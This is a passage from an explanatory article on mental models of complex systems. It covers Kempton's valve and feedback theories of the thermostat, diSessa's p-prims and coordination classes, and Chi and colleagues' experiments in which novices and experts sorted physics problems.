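# How lay people and experts understand complex systems: concrete and abstract mental models, and what explanations can convey

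## What is a mental model, and what can "concrete" and "abstract" mean?

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to explain what the system does and predict what it will do next. Almost everyone has a mental model of a home heating system, a mortgage or a chatbot. Lay people, who have no training in the domain, often have different models from experts, who have long training or practice in it. People often summarize the difference by calling lay understanding concrete and expert understanding abstract.

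That contrast comes from experiments around 1981 that compared physicists with novices who were just beginning to learn physics. Writers often cite Andrea diSessa's theory of untrained intuition alongside it, although diSessa disputed the contrast. This matters in practice because people now have to understand statistical and machine-learning systems they did not build, and someone has to decide how to explain those systems. But "concrete" and "abstract" each have several meanings, and the summary can be true under one meaning and false under another.

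### Where the idea came from

The modern idea of a mental model goes back to Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), which described thinking as a process in three steps. A person translates an outside event into symbols, works on those symbols to produce others, and translates these back into a prediction about the world. This lets an engineer work out whether a bridge will bear a train without building bridges to test. The symbols count as a model because the relations among them match those in the thing they represent; they need not look like it. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds up oscillations of different frequencies, so that their sum rises and falls as the water does. Craik also observed that any such model must break down somewhere because it differs from its object.

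Two books called *Mental Models* came out in 1983, and Anderson, Howe and Tolmie note that one is fairly general while the other deals with specific cases. In the general one, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argues that people reason by building a temporary model of each possibility they have in mind and reading the conclusion off it. Suppose objects A, B and C stand in a row from left to right, with D in front of A and E in front of C. Anyone who pictures this arrangement can see that D is to the left of E, without applying a rule of logic. However, a mental model need not be a visual image. Johnson-Laird later reported in *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010) that people reason most slowly about relations that are easy to picture, such as "dirtier than", probably because irrelevant visual detail gets in the way.

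Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited the other book. Its chapters cover people's long-term knowledge of subjects such as electricity, moving objects, heat and navigation in Micronesia. Most research on lay people and experts follows this second line of work. In *Mental Models, Psychology of*, Gentner (2002) defines a mental model as a representation of a domain or situation that supports understanding, reasoning and prediction.

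Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the volume's opening chapter, distinguishes four things: the target system, *t*; a conceptual model of it, *C(t)*, which teachers and designers invent and try to make accurate and complete; the user's own model, *M(t)*; and the researcher's account of the user's model, *C(M(t))*. Norman found that users' models were incomplete, unstable and hard to "run" in the head. Experienced calculator users pressed CLEAR several times even on machines that did not need it, and some knew the extra presses were unnecessary. The habit worked on every calculator and spared them from remembering how the machines differed.

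The term "mental model" can easily be stretched to cover everything a person knows. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, warned that research would then discover only that people have to know something to do their jobs. They defined a mental model by what it lets a person do: describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it functions and what state it is in, and predict its future states. They admitted that this did not fully solve the problem. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a 1987 report for the US National Research Council, used a narrower definition, in which a user has a model only once they know enough about how the system works to try out an action mentally before taking it. Memorizing a string of commands, or knowing several methods and when to use each, is not enough.

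### Two theories of a thermostat

*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) found that people held different mental models of the home thermostat. The study drew on general interviews about energy with 30 Michigan households, and on 8 more focused interviews, with 12 people, about comfort and thermostats. The usual American furnace ran at a single rate, and the thermostat switched it on when the room fell below the chosen temperature and off when the room reached it. People with what Kempton named the feedback theory knew that the dial sets a target. A farmer explained that once the house reaches it, "she'll kick off automatically". People with the valve theory thought the dial worked something like a tap, with a higher setting making the heat come out faster.

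Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, was the clearest valve theorist. He compared the thermostat dial to a gas pedal, which gives more power the harder you push it. He thought that he, not the thermostat, kept the house at an even temperature, by finding a setting at which the heat coming in equaled the heat being lost.

In a cold house, a valve theorist turns the dial far up to get heat quickly and turns it back later, while a feedback theorist sets the temperature he wants, because a higher setting would not make the furnace run any harder. The feedback theorist is right about the furnace, but Kempton points out that someone who has just come in from the cold is still wearing cold clothes and sitting among cold walls, so air warmer than normal will make that person comfortable sooner. When the weather turns colder, a valve theorist would turn the heat up and a feedback theorist would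 leave it alone. In many houses turning it up is correct, because the outlying rooms cool down.

The valve theory also gives the right answer about turning the heat down at night, because it links a lower setting directly to lower fuel use. One woman's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, insisted that reheating the house and everything in it would take more fuel than leaving the setting alone. He was wrong because he understood the thermostat as a switch but had no theory of heat loss, so he didn't account for a cooler house losing less heat all night.

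Kempton concluded that a theory useful for designing thermostats may not be a good one for using them. He slightly overstates the case. Someone who holds the feedback theory can still choose a higher target for half an hour when they feel cold, and someone who holds the valve theory could also make the husband's mistake, by supposing that the valve has to open extra wide in the morning.

The evidence that these theories drive behavior is weaker than retellings suggest. Devices in 26 New Jersey townhouses had logged thermostat settings every hour for two years, and Kempton presented the records from two of them. In one house, the setting changed mostly around 8 a.m., noon and early evening. In the other, someone moved the dial almost every waking hour, over a range from 61 to 85 °F. The two patterns fit the two theories, but Kempton never interviewed these households, and he acknowledged that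 a family quarrel about the temperature could also produce constant adjustment. Gentner's article describes the records as fitting the two models nicely and calls the valve pattern extremely expensive in fuel, but Kempton thought frequent adjustment need not raise consumption, as long as someone remembers to turn the dial back down.

Of the 12 people in the focused interviews, 2 gave the valve theory in full and at least 3 more gave part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of the residents said that a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans use at least part of the valve theory, and suspected that most people combine it with the feedback theory.

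In a later doctoral thesis, Revell looked for "timer" and "switch" theories as well as Kempton's two. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* used 12 months of records from smart radiator valves in 47 flats, and put 24.5% of the households in a group that adjusted the controls little or not at all. Making few or no adjustments is consistent with holding the feedback theory, but equally consistent with having no theory.

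### What makes a system complex

A heated house is a small system, but it has the features that make larger ones hard to understand. It has several interacting parts: the switch, the furnace, the air, the walls and the weather. It has delays, since the room warms long after someone turns the dial. It also has an effect at one level that arises from events at another. People feel an even temperature because the furnace alternates between full output and none while the building loses heat, though no part of the house gives out steady heat. Bill noticed the even temperature and attributed it to the person at the dial.

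In a system with more parts, opposite causes can produce the same reading. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in Gentner's account, operators saw that the coolant was at high pressure, concluded that there was too much of it, and pumped large amounts off. In fact there was dangerously little, and the pressure was rising because the coolant was turning to steam. Delays also cause trouble, because a person may take three more actions before seeing the result of the first. Researchers who study the control of ships and aircraft therefore often assume that the operator uses a mental model to anticipate a slow response.

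### How researchers find out what someone's model is

Nobody can inspect a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what people say, draw, group together, predict or do. Which of these they use affects what they find.

Researchers usually start studying mental models with interviews, but their questions can affect the answers. Bill told Kempton that he was ignorant about thermostats and could not give a technical description of one. When Kempton asked instead how the thermostat worked in relation to what Bill did with it, Bill came up with a complete theory on the spot. Further questions led him to a partial feedback theory, which he needed to explain why his parents' furnace went on and off during the night. Seven months later he said that the questioning had forced this theory on him and that he had since forgotten it. Question order also affected the answers in a survey of 43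 college students that Kempton cites. The share who said they would turn the dial past the temperature they wanted ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on which questions about similar situations came first.

Some researchers ask people to think aloud while they work. Rouse and Morris judged that this reveals what people are thinking about but little of how they think, and that someone who thinks in spatial layouts may distort them by putting them into words. Air traffic controllers had trouble describing their "picture" of the traffic. Operators in a process-control study explained what they would do and then did something else. These problems complicate any comparison of lay people with experts, since an expert's skill may be harder to put into words than a lay person's, and an expert may also give the textbook account that the interviewer seems to want.

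Drawings avoid some of the problems with words but create others. *Waypoints on a journey of discovery* compares, in a South African river catchment, a graphical method built around actors, resources, dynamics and interactions with a text-based method built on interviews. It finds both useful, alone or combined. But people who have to draw resources and the links between them will produce parts and links even if they don't normally think that way. Much of the evidence for the concrete-abstract contrast comes from sorting tasks, in which people group problems or pictures that seem to them to belong together, and researchers infer from the groups which features those people noticed.

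The firmest way to check for a mental model is to ask people for predictions. People with different models of the same system should make different errors, and researchers can choose problems that reveal those errors. Gentner describes an experiment on simple electric circuits in which some people thought of current as water flowing through pipes and others as a crowd moving through halls. In the water model a battery is a pump, which makes combinations of batteries easier to think about, while in the crowd model a resistor is a gate, which makes combinations of resistors easier. People were more accurate about the combinations that their model made easier, which is hard to explain if the analogies were only a manner of speaking.

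### Five senses of "concrete" and "abstract"

Bill is clearly a lay person, but whether his theory is concrete depends on which of five contrasts between "concrete" and "abstract" we mean.

| Sense | Concrete end | Abstract end |
|---|---|---|
| Visible versus hidden | What a person can see, hear or touch | What a person has to infer |
| Particular case versus general rule | Knowledge of one device or situation | A rule that carries over to many |
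| Parts versus process and purpose | The components | What the components do together, and what for |
| Step-by-step mechanism versus goal or bottom line | The chain of causes, link by link | The result that matters to the person |
| Familiar versus unfamiliar | Ideas close to everyday experience | Ideas far from everyday experience |

Bill's theory is at the concrete end of *visible versus hidden*, because he trusted what he had felt with his hand as a boy, when the vents were hotter at some settings than at others. It is also at the concrete end of *familiar versus unfamiliar*, because he based it on gas pedals and faucets. Self-regulating devices are rarer in everyday life, and few people ever watch one at work.

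Bill is at the abstract end of *particular case versus general rule*. He assumed a linear relation between lever position and heat output, and he applied the same rule to stove burners, electric mixers and cars. Kempton called a belief like Bill's a "theory" because it rests on abstractions that apply to many analogous situations. Some lay knowledge is less general. Gentner describes novices who explain a towel drying in the sun and a puddle drying up in completely different ways, and who see no connection between the two.

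Bill is also abstract in the third sense, *parts versus process and purpose*. He could name no component beyond "some kind of heat generating system", yet he could describe a balance between heat entering and heat leaving. He is mostly abstract in the fourth sense, *step-by-step mechanism versus goal or bottom line*, too. He understood that moving the lever further meant more warmth, but he could give no steps in between, except for the car, where he could talk about fluid going into the engine and explosions. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman makes a related distinction between the goals a person starts with and the physical variables they must act on. The third and fourth senses overlap, but someone who recounts a process step by step is abstract in the third and concrete in the fourth.

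A heating engineer's model is in many ways the reverse of Bill's. It includes a switch that the engineer infers and most users never see, so it is abstract in the first sense. But it is concrete in the third and fourth senses, because the engineer can name the parts and trace the steps. The engineer can also state the purpose and the bottom line, which are most of what Bill knows.

Some well-known scales of abstraction merge several of these senses. Rouse and Morris report one by the engineer Jens Rasmussen that runs from physical form through physical function, functional structure and abstract function to purpose. The scale suits an expert who moves between its levels, but someone who knows only what a machine is for would be at the most abstract level.

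An abstract model is not necessarily deep either. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (XAI means explainable artificial intelligence), Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and grade each from shallow to deep. One of their examples is a short program that prints the verses of a counting song. A person with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song, while a person with deep comprehension sees how the falling count ends the loop and could use the same construction for a different task. The first person knows the bottom line, which is abstract in the fourth sense, but could not explain why the song stops.

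## What is untrained knowledge made of, according to diSessa?

Andrea diSessa has spent decades studying ideas in physics like Bill's belief that moving a lever further brings more heat. In his view, which he calls knowledge in pieces, people without training have a great many small intuitions, each of which comes to mind only in some situations. The main rival view is that they hold something more like a coherent but wrong theory. The two views lead to different ways of explaining things, because a teacher who thinks students hold a wrong theory will try to replace it, while one who thinks they have many intuitions can look for some to build on.

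### Steering an object that obeys Newton's laws

diSessa (1982), in *Unlearning Aristotelian Physics*, described six sixth-graders near Boston who learned to steer a "dynaturtle", an object on a computer screen that moves according to Newton's laws. The children could turn it left or right in steps of 30 degrees, or give it a kick in the direction it was facing. Turning it did not change its path, and between kicks it glided on in a straight line at a constant speed.

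The children had to hit a target as gently as they could. It lay up and to the right, at 45 degrees, so the 30-degree steps kept them from aiming straight at it. Most of them sent the dynaturtle straight up until it was level with the target, turned it to the right and kicked. They expected it to turn a square corner, but it went off diagonally, and they complained loudly that the machine was not working.

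The machine was working, because a kick adds to whatever motion an object already has. Suppose we write a velocity as two numbers, rightward speed and then upward speed. The first kick gives (0, 1). A sideways kick of the same strength adds (1, 0), so the object moves diagonally at (1, 1). The children expected (1, 0), as if the second kick had cancelled the first. To turn the corner with a single kick, they would have needed (1, −1), a kick down and to the right.

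A girl named Donna insisted "There must be a way" and took a mallet and a tennis ball to test the sideways hit. When an observer later suggested the backward kick, she refused to consider it. Some days later, the observer asked her to imagine one kick to stop the dynaturtle and another to send it toward the target, with less and less time between them. She then proposed the diagonal kick herself.

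diSessa called the children's expectation Aristotelian, meaning that objects simply move in the direction you push them. None of the children shed it completely in two weeks. But several learned to steer well, often by stopping the dynaturtle before sending it off in a new direction, and a boy named Jack knew without being told that stopping it would take as many kicks as starting it. So the children also had an intuition about canceling that agreed with Newton.

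Two observations count against the possibility that the children carried their expectation over from an earlier program they had used, in which a "turtle" always moved the way it faced. Jack turned the dynaturtle well before the corner and waited to kick, so he understood that the direction it faced and the direction it moved were separate. Twelve adults without physics training, whom diSessa observed informally, also began with much the same strategies, although in about an hour they progressed as far as the children had in two weeks.

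Physics lessons made less difference than one might hope. Jane, a first-year MIT student who had taken a year of high-school physics and nearly a term at university, tried the square corner in seven of her first ten games. She could add vectors faultlessly on paper, but for most of the session she didn't connect this with what she saw on the screen. When she did, she used vector addition to work out why some of her intuitive strategies succeeded, and she kept using those strategies.

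In 1982 diSessa still wrote of the children's "theories". But Jane had both kinds of knowledge and used the untrained kind, so she had not replaced a wrong theory with a right one. He suggested that even an expert's grasp of an idea like vector addition consists of many partial understandings and knowledge of when to use each.

### P-prims

diSessa later named these small intuitions phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. A p-prim is a simple expectation, drawn from familiar events, about what happens in a certain kind of situation. diSessa (2014), in *The Construction of Causal Schemes*, calls p-prims primitive in two senses: people feel no need to explain them, and each comes to mind as a whole. He estimates that there are hundreds or thousands. The table shows six of those that diSessa (2002), in *Why "Conceptual Ecology" Is a Good Idea*, describes.

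| P-prim | What it leads people to expect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ohm's p-prim | More effort brings more result, and more resistance brings less | Pushing harder to get more effect |
| Force as a mover | Things go in the direction you push them | A push or a toss |
| Dying away | Motion that something has started fades by itself | The sound of a struck bell |
| Dynamic balance | Two opposing efforts can cancel out | Two equally strong people pushing against each other |
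| Overcoming | When one of two opposing efforts grows or weakens, the outcome switches | One of those people pushes harder and moves the other back |
| Return to equilibrium | A system that is out of balance goes back by itself | Water leveling in a pan |

Ohm's p-prim is named after the law that electric current rises with voltage and falls with resistance. In *Conceptual Change in a Microcosm*, diSessa (2017) notes that people also use it to think about throwing a ball harder or working harder to get better grades. Bill's theory of the thermostat looks like another example.

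People use a p-prim by recognizing a situation as being of a certain kind, without deliberately choosing the p-prim. Small changes in how the situation looks or in what they are attending to can change what they recognize. In one of his interviews with a first-year university student he calls J, diSessa showed her a drawing of two large, equal weights hanging from a pulley, with a tiny weight added to one of them. J said that the heavier side would go down a little and come to rest. When the interviewer asked why it would stop, she changed her mind and said, correctly, that it would keep going all the way down. She said of her first answer, "I don't know why I said that."

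According to diSessa, J first saw the pulley as springy, giving way in proportion to the disturbance, and the question made her lose this view. He concedes that she may have hidden it rather than lost it, but he thinks the rest of her interviews are evidence against this.

diSessa argues that a theory with hundreds or thousands of p-prims can't explain just any answer after the fact, because each p-prim brings further expectations that an interviewer can check. If J had kept to her first answer but denied that a heavier weight would sink further, she would have contradicted his reading. This safeguard works when an interview is long enough for such checks, but it offers little protection when a researcher has only one short answer.

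diSessa (2018), in *A Friendly Introduction to "Knowledge in Pieces"*, says that calling a p-prim a false belief is a category error. The p-prim that things go in the direction you push them works very well for objects at rest, as most objects around us are, but fails for objects that are already moving. It would be false as a claim about all objects, but people do not hold it as one. They use it when it occurs to them, and they may not know that they have it.

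So a teacher can't just ask students to examine a p-prim and reject it. Everyday language has no words for most p-prims, and students would be wrong to reject an idea that usually works and might later become part of a correct understanding. People can still make plainly wrong predictions from p-prims, as the children did about the corner, but diSessa attributes the error to using the p-prim in that situation.

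### J and K explain a tossed ball

J's best-known interviews concerned a ball thrown straight up. In the expert's explanation, as diSessa describes it in a history of the field, gravity slows the ball until its velocity reaches zero at the peak, then speeds it up on the way down. No upward force acts on the ball after it leaves the hand. J gave this explanation fluently when the interviewer first asked.

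When the interviewer then asked what happens at the peak of the toss, J began to rebuild her explanation. She said that air resistance got stronger and stronger, then added an upward force that was equal to gravity "in equilibrium for a second" at the top. She decided that this force came from the hand and could last only for a limited time. Within a few minutes she was describing the toss as a contest in which the upward force starts out stronger, gravity matches it at the peak, and gravity then overcomes it.

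The interviewer had chosen the question to produce this effect. At the peak the ball changes direction, which looks like one influence overcoming another. J's explanation had only one influence, so she had to find a second. In diSessa's analysis, her new account combined four p-prims: force as a mover, dynamic balance, overcoming, and dying away.

Over the next four sessions the interviewer returned to the toss and criticized J's account more and more directly. He asked how the upward force could be gone at the peak and also balance gravity there. In the last two sessions he gave her computer-based lessons on force and motion, including the physicist's explanation of the toss. J then explained the toss perfectly. But when he asked her to leave out an incidental point about energy, she went back to explaining it with two forces. She kept switching between the two explanations over months of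 interviews. Afterward, diSessa reports, she said that other people might think she had described the toss in two ways, but that to her they were the same explanation.

K, another student in the same study, began with the two-force explanation. When the interviewer redirected her attention in a similar way, she switched to the correct explanation, said she had changed her mind, and gave her reasons. She did not use the two-force explanation again.

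A test that scored only first answers would have marked J right and K wrong. diSessa uses the pair to argue that researchers need to watch people think over time and in varied situations, and J's case does make it hard to say that a person simply has or lacks a misconception. K's case fits the rival view better, because she stated one explanation, gave reasons for dropping it and adopted another, roughly as someone would replace a theory. diSessa also describes J as a dramatic case, with an unusual and often unhelpful idea of what physics knowledge is. These two cases don't show how common either pattern is.

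### Coordination classes

An expert should explain the toss the same way whichever part of it the interviewer asks about. Because the p-prims a person uses change with the situation, diSessa needed a different model for an expert's concept, which he calls a coordination class. A coordination class is a large system of knowledge for finding out one kind of information, such as where something is or what forces act on it, in many situations.

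This takes two steps, noticing and inferring. Someone who notices that a cat is above a mat and touching it can infer that the cat is on the mat. diSessa uses an example from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget to show that a person can notice correctly and still infer wrongly. A fast red train and a slow blue train leave a station together. The red train stops first, and the blue train runs on for a while but never catches up. Some children say that the red train ran for a longer time, even though they agree that the blue train was still running when the red one stopped. They have noticed the right fact but infer time from distance, which works for one train or for trains moving at the same speed.

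A person also has to recognize when a concept is relevant. diSessa describes a statistics student who could apply the law of large numbers to coin tosses but at first did not see that it applied to a game spinner.

The hardest requirement is alignment, which means that every way of reaching an answer must give the same result. For example, a student watching a puck glide across ice may notice that it is moving and infer that a force must be pushing it. The same student may notice that its speed and direction are constant and infer from Newton's first law that no net force acts on it. (diSessa's chapter mistakenly names the third law here.) Both observations are correct, but the conclusions contradict each other.

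J had trouble with alignment too. She knew the principle of action and reaction, that when one object pushes another, the second pushes back equally hard. She applied it to her chair, which she said pushed up on her with 130 pounds, and to a hand pushing a book. But when the book slid over a table, she accepted that the table pushed backward on the book and denied that the book pushed forward on the table. Even when the interviewer put a sheet of paper under the book and the book dragged it along, J saw no force and said the book was "just bringing the paper with it". diSessa attributes this to another p-prim, that something in contact with a moving object simply moves with it, so no force seems necessary.

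Training can even make alignment worse for a time. diSessa describes a 2005 experiment in which Dufresne and colleagues showed university students of engineering and social science several computer simulations of a ball rolling along a track that dipped and came back up to its original height. The students picked the motion that looked most realistic. When they saw only this ball, the engineering students preferred the correct motion. The researchers also showed the same motions with a second ball rolling at a constant speed along a level track beside the first. The social science students' judgments hardly changed, but the engineering students now preferred a motion that nobody had thought realistic before, and they did much worse than the social science students.

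In the correct motion, the ball speeds up on the way down and slows to its original speed on the way up, so it comes out of the dip ahead of the ball on the level track. In interviews, the researchers found that the second ball had made the engineers attend to how the two balls moved relative to each other, and they then felt that things ought to come out even. diSessa suggests that engineering courses had taught them to trust balancing before they had learned exactly what balances. The principle is sound for energy, because the ball gains energy of motion as it loses height, and the two changes cancel. The interviews support the claim about what the engineers noticed more directly than the claim about what their courses had taught them. diSessa gives no group sizes, so his account does not show how reliable the reversal is.

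People who have developed a coordination class still keep small pieces of knowledge tied to particular situations. diSessa cites a 1995 study in which Smith examined how students who had mastered fractions solved problems. They used many different strategies, each suited to particular numbers, and used the general methods they had learned in school mostly when nothing else worked. According to diSessa, experts also keep p-prims, but a physicist no longer accepts "more effort, more result" as an explanation that needs no further support.

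### Pieces or theories?

Researchers already knew of J's two-force explanation when she gave it. In 1983 the psychologist Michael McCloskey had described it as part of an "impetus theory" that many untrained people hold. In this theory, setting an object in motion gives it an internal force that keeps it moving, and the object slows and stops as that force runs out.

There is good evidence that the error is widespread and hard to teach away. *The Changing Meanings of Force* (Ioannides and Vosniadou, 2002) describes a study in which Clement asked 34 first-year engineering students to draw the forces on a coin thrown upward. Only 12% were correct, and 90% of the others drew an upward force as well as gravity. In two other groups of engineering students, who had finished a mechanics course, 28% and 30% were correct. When Viennot showed students six of a juggler's balls in the air, at different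 points in their paths, more than half of the students thought that different forces were acting on the balls.

But many people could make the same mistake about a coin without any of them holding a theory. To show that people hold a theory, researchers need to find the same person using the same idea in different situations. *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force* (diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly, 2004) cites an experiment by Ranney in which people drew the path of a pendulum bob that comes loose in mid-swing and of a trapeze artist who lets go. The two cases are physically alike, but only 20% of people drew matching paths. Even among those who said the situations were fundamentally similar, only 31% did. Other experiments gave mixed results. In a 1992 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, students' predictions varied with the situation, but their explanations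 were fairly consistent.

Stella Vosniadou defends a more cautious version of the theory view than McCloskey's. She argues that children build a "framework theory" from everyday experience and what their culture tells them. They assume, for example, that rest is the natural state of objects and that motion needs explaining. Children do not know they have this theory, and it is less systematic than a scientist's, but it limits which explanations make sense to them. When they learn some science, they often add it to the framework without giving up what conflicts with it.

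Ioannides and Vosniadou tested the idea of a framework theory against diSessa's view. A child with a framework theory should answer questions about force consistently, while a child with only fragments should not. The researchers interviewed 105 children aged 4 to 15 at one school in Thessaloniki, Greece. They showed each child 27 drawings of objects of different sizes, some at rest and some moving, and asked whether any forces were acting on them. They classified 93 of the children (88.6%) as consistently using one of a small number of meanings of force. Younger children tended to think of force as something inside an object, linked to its weight. Older children thought that objects acquire force when something sets them moving. This second meaning was well established by age 12, and high-school physics did not change it much, though students added ideas about gravity and about pushes and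 pulls.

diSessa and colleagues then ran a study that followed this one closely, with children of similar ages and many of the same questions, and failed to find the same consistency. In a second study they asked about a wider range of situations. Children responded to more features of each situation than the Greek study had considered, and changed their answers systematically when those features changed. Even children who seemed to share one meaning of force thought about the new situations in quite different ways. The researchers concluded that students' ideas are not random, but also not systematic enough to sum up in a few meanings.

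Part of the disagreement may come from how each team decided what counts as consistent. In a 2011 study, Clark, D'Angelo and Schleigh tested this by applying both teams' scoring methods to answers from five countries. diSessa, who is a party to the dispute, reports that the results agreed uniformly with his and not with those of Ioannides and Vosniadou. But Clark's later paper, *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence* (2014), describes substantial variation across the international studies, both in how consistent students were and in which meanings of force were most common. A comparison of students in two Turkish cities found no difference between the cities, but differences by grade level and academic major. Clark also notes that both perspectives have changed since the original studies.

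The two sides were also measuring somewhat different things. Ioannides and Vosniadou say they studied the meaning of the word "force", and a child could use a word consistently while making inconsistent predictions about how things move. They also accept that people have something like p-prims, which they take to be the many sensory experiences from which children build narrow theories. The two sides still disagree about how much of this building happens before instruction.

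The evidence about force favors diSessa over the idea that people apply a single theory everywhere. He has not ruled out smaller theories that people apply only in some situations. Interviews also make the question harder to settle, because people can build a coherent account while they answer. J did so in a few minutes, and Bill did so while Kempton questioned him.

### A class that worked out how things warm up

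The two views also disagree about what learners can do with their untrained ideas. diSessa examined this in a class of six early high-school students who had three one-hour lessons on how objects warm up or cool down to the temperature around them. The correct rule is Newton's law of cooling:

dT/dt = k (T_surroundings − T)

Here T is the object's temperature, dT/dt is how fast it is changing, and k is a constant that depends on the object and its setting. Suppose k is 0.1 per minute and the room is at 25 °C. A drink at 5 °C then warms at 2 degrees per minute. At 15 °C it warms at 1 degree per minute, and at 23 °C at only 0.2. The change is fast at first and then slows down.

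On the first day, the students discussed what happens to a glass of cold milk left on a table, drew graphs of their guesses, and measured the temperature of test tubes in baths of warmer or colder water. The teacher planned to introduce the rule later. Early on the second day, while the class was discussing why the temperature changed quickly and then slowly, a student called W said that liquids like to be in equilibrium. When they are far from it, he said, "they sort of freak out" and work harder to get there, then calm down and drift as they get closer. The others laughed, but soon adopted this as their best explanation. Later, without prompting, they stopped talking about freaking out and said, in effect, that the difference in temperature drives the speed of the change.

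diSessa could trace the steps because he had already described most of the p-prims involved. W began with the expectation that things out of balance settle back, quickly at first and then more slowly. People usually feel that this just happens, and do not look for anything that causes it. W filled the gap with a chain of causes. A larger difference makes the liquid more agitated, the agitated liquid works harder, and by Ohm's p-prim more effort brings a faster result. He also attached the effort to the difference in temperature and the result to the speed of change, which is what made the explanation correct. Another student, R, had already said that the water was "shocked", but she had not made those connections. diSessa says that he does not fully understand how W got them right.

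diSessa argues from this case against two prominent accounts of learning. Susan Carey and Marianne Wiser hold that students begin with a wrong theory of heat, in which a hot or cold object acts on other things by itself. Wiser designed lessons to keep students from borrowing from that theory. Michelene Chi holds that students mistakenly explain heating as one thing acting on another, when they need a different kind of explanation, in which the effect emerges from many small interactions. She advises teachers not to build a bridge from the old idea to the new one. Yet W's class reached Newton's law by treating the water as an agent that tries harder, which is the kind of thinking that Chi regards as the obstacle. And the p-prims they used came from diSessa's earlier research on force and motion, which had included no questions about heat.

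The case is good evidence that untrained ideas can contribute to a correct understanding, but weaker evidence against the two rival accounts. The students learned a rule about temperature and never used the concept of heat, so Chi could reply that they had not made the change she considers hard, and diSessa accepts that his case cannot refute this. He also identified the p-prims in the students' words himself, using his own catalogue, although he had compiled it years earlier for a different subject.

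diSessa presents the class as proof that such learning is possible, and says that his data suggest it is uncommon. He had looked for explanations that students worked out for themselves in three classes with very similar lessons. In one of the other classes, diSessa reports, students put together a similar set of intuitions into an explanation that they all came to share, and it was wrong.

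## Do novices think concretely and experts abstractly?

In the best-known sorting experiments behind the contrast between concrete and abstract thinking, Michelene Chi and two colleagues found that novices grouped physics problems by the objects in them, while experts grouped them by the laws of physics. diSessa and two colleagues later argued that a sorting task cannot reveal how abstractly novices can think.

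### Sorting 24 textbook problems

For *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser took 24 mechanics problems from eight chapters of a standard textbook and typed each one on a card. The experts were eight advanced doctoral students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The researchers asked everyone to group the problems by how they would solve them, but did not allow pencil and paper, so nobody could solve one first.

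The doctoral students and the undergraduates made about the same number of groups, averaging 8.4 and 8.6. When they sorted the cards again, people in both sets made nearly the same groups as they had the first time. The doctoral students took longer on the first sort, at 45 seconds a problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

The two groups differed in which problems they put together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about spinning disks, and seven paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the doctoral students paired two problems that looked quite different but could be solved with conservation of energy, the principle that energy changes form without any being lost. Six also paired two that called for Newton's second law, F = ma. The table shows how many undergraduates and doctoral students used some of the main labels. Chi and colleagues listed a label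 for a group only if at least two people in it had used it, so a missing label may mean that one person used it.

| Label for a group of problems | Doctoral students (of 8) | Undergraduates (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's second law | 6 | 0 or 1 |
| Energy principles | 6 | 0 or 1 |
| Momentum principles | 6 | 2 |
| Angular motion | 6 | 7 |
| Center of mass | 5 | 5 |
| Springs | 2 | 6 |
| Inclined planes | 0 or 1 | 4 |
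| Kinetic energy | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Pulleys | 0 or 1 | 3 |

Chi and colleagues concluded that experts sort physics problems by deep structure, the law that governs the solution, while novices sort them by surface structure, which includes the objects in a problem, the physics terms in its wording and how the objects are arranged.

The table supports them, though less neatly than most retellings suggest. Two undergraduates had a category for momentum principles, and two doctoral students had one for springs. The undergraduates' most popular label, angular motion, was also popular with the doctoral students. Chi and colleagues acknowledged that neither the undergraduates nor the doctoral students had sorted by the literal text alone. The undergraduates, for example, had to notice that a merry-go-round is a rotating disk.

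### The same objects under different laws

To test whether people sort problems by object or by physical law, Chi and colleagues put together 20 more problems. Springs, for example, appeared in some problems about forces and in others about energy or momentum. If novices sort by object and experts by law, novices should group all the spring problems together and experts should split them up.

One pair of problems differed only in the final question. A man lowers himself to the ground by a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. One problem asks for the tension in the rope, and the other asks how fast the man is moving when he lands. Suppose he weighs 80 kg, the block weighs 60 kg and he starts 7 meters up. To find the tension, we can apply F = ma to the man and the block, which gives their acceleration:

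a = (80 − 60) × 9.8 / (80 + 60) = 1.4 m/s²

The rope therefore pulls on the man with a force of 80 × (9.8 − 1.4) = 672 newtons. To find his speed, we can set the energy that the man and block lose in height equal to the energy they gain in motion:

(80 − 60) × 9.8 × 7 = ½ × (80 + 60) × v²

This gives v² = 19.6, so v is about 4.4 meters per second. The researchers therefore classified the tension question as a force problem and the speed question as an energy problem.

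They illustrated their results with four people's groupings. A novice who had taken one mechanics course made groups such as "Spring" and "Always a block of some mass hanging down", which mixed force problems with energy problems. He labeled one group "Conservation of Energy", although it held two problems that mentioned energy but depended mainly on momentum. A doctoral student made three groups, one for each law, but placed four problems differently from the researchers. A professor disagreed with them about only one problem, though he had already spent a good deal of time thinking about how to solve each problem. A fourth-year physics major fell in between. He recognized force problems but kept separate groups for those with pulleys, springs and inclined planes.

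Four people can show what the predicted pattern looks like, but not how common it is. It is also hard to say which law a problem belongs to. The speed question has a second solution, because an acceleration of 1.4 m/s² over 7 meters also gives v² = 2 × 1.4 × 7 = 19.6. Chi and colleagues knew that some of their problems had two solutions, and listed each under the law that their assistant, an engineering student, thought gave the simplest or most elegant one. Mason and Singh (2011), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, report that when they asked physics professors about this rule, many replied that any grouping based on a correct solution was expert. Mason and Singh decided not to repeat this part of Chi and colleagues' work.

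### Two ways to picture a problem

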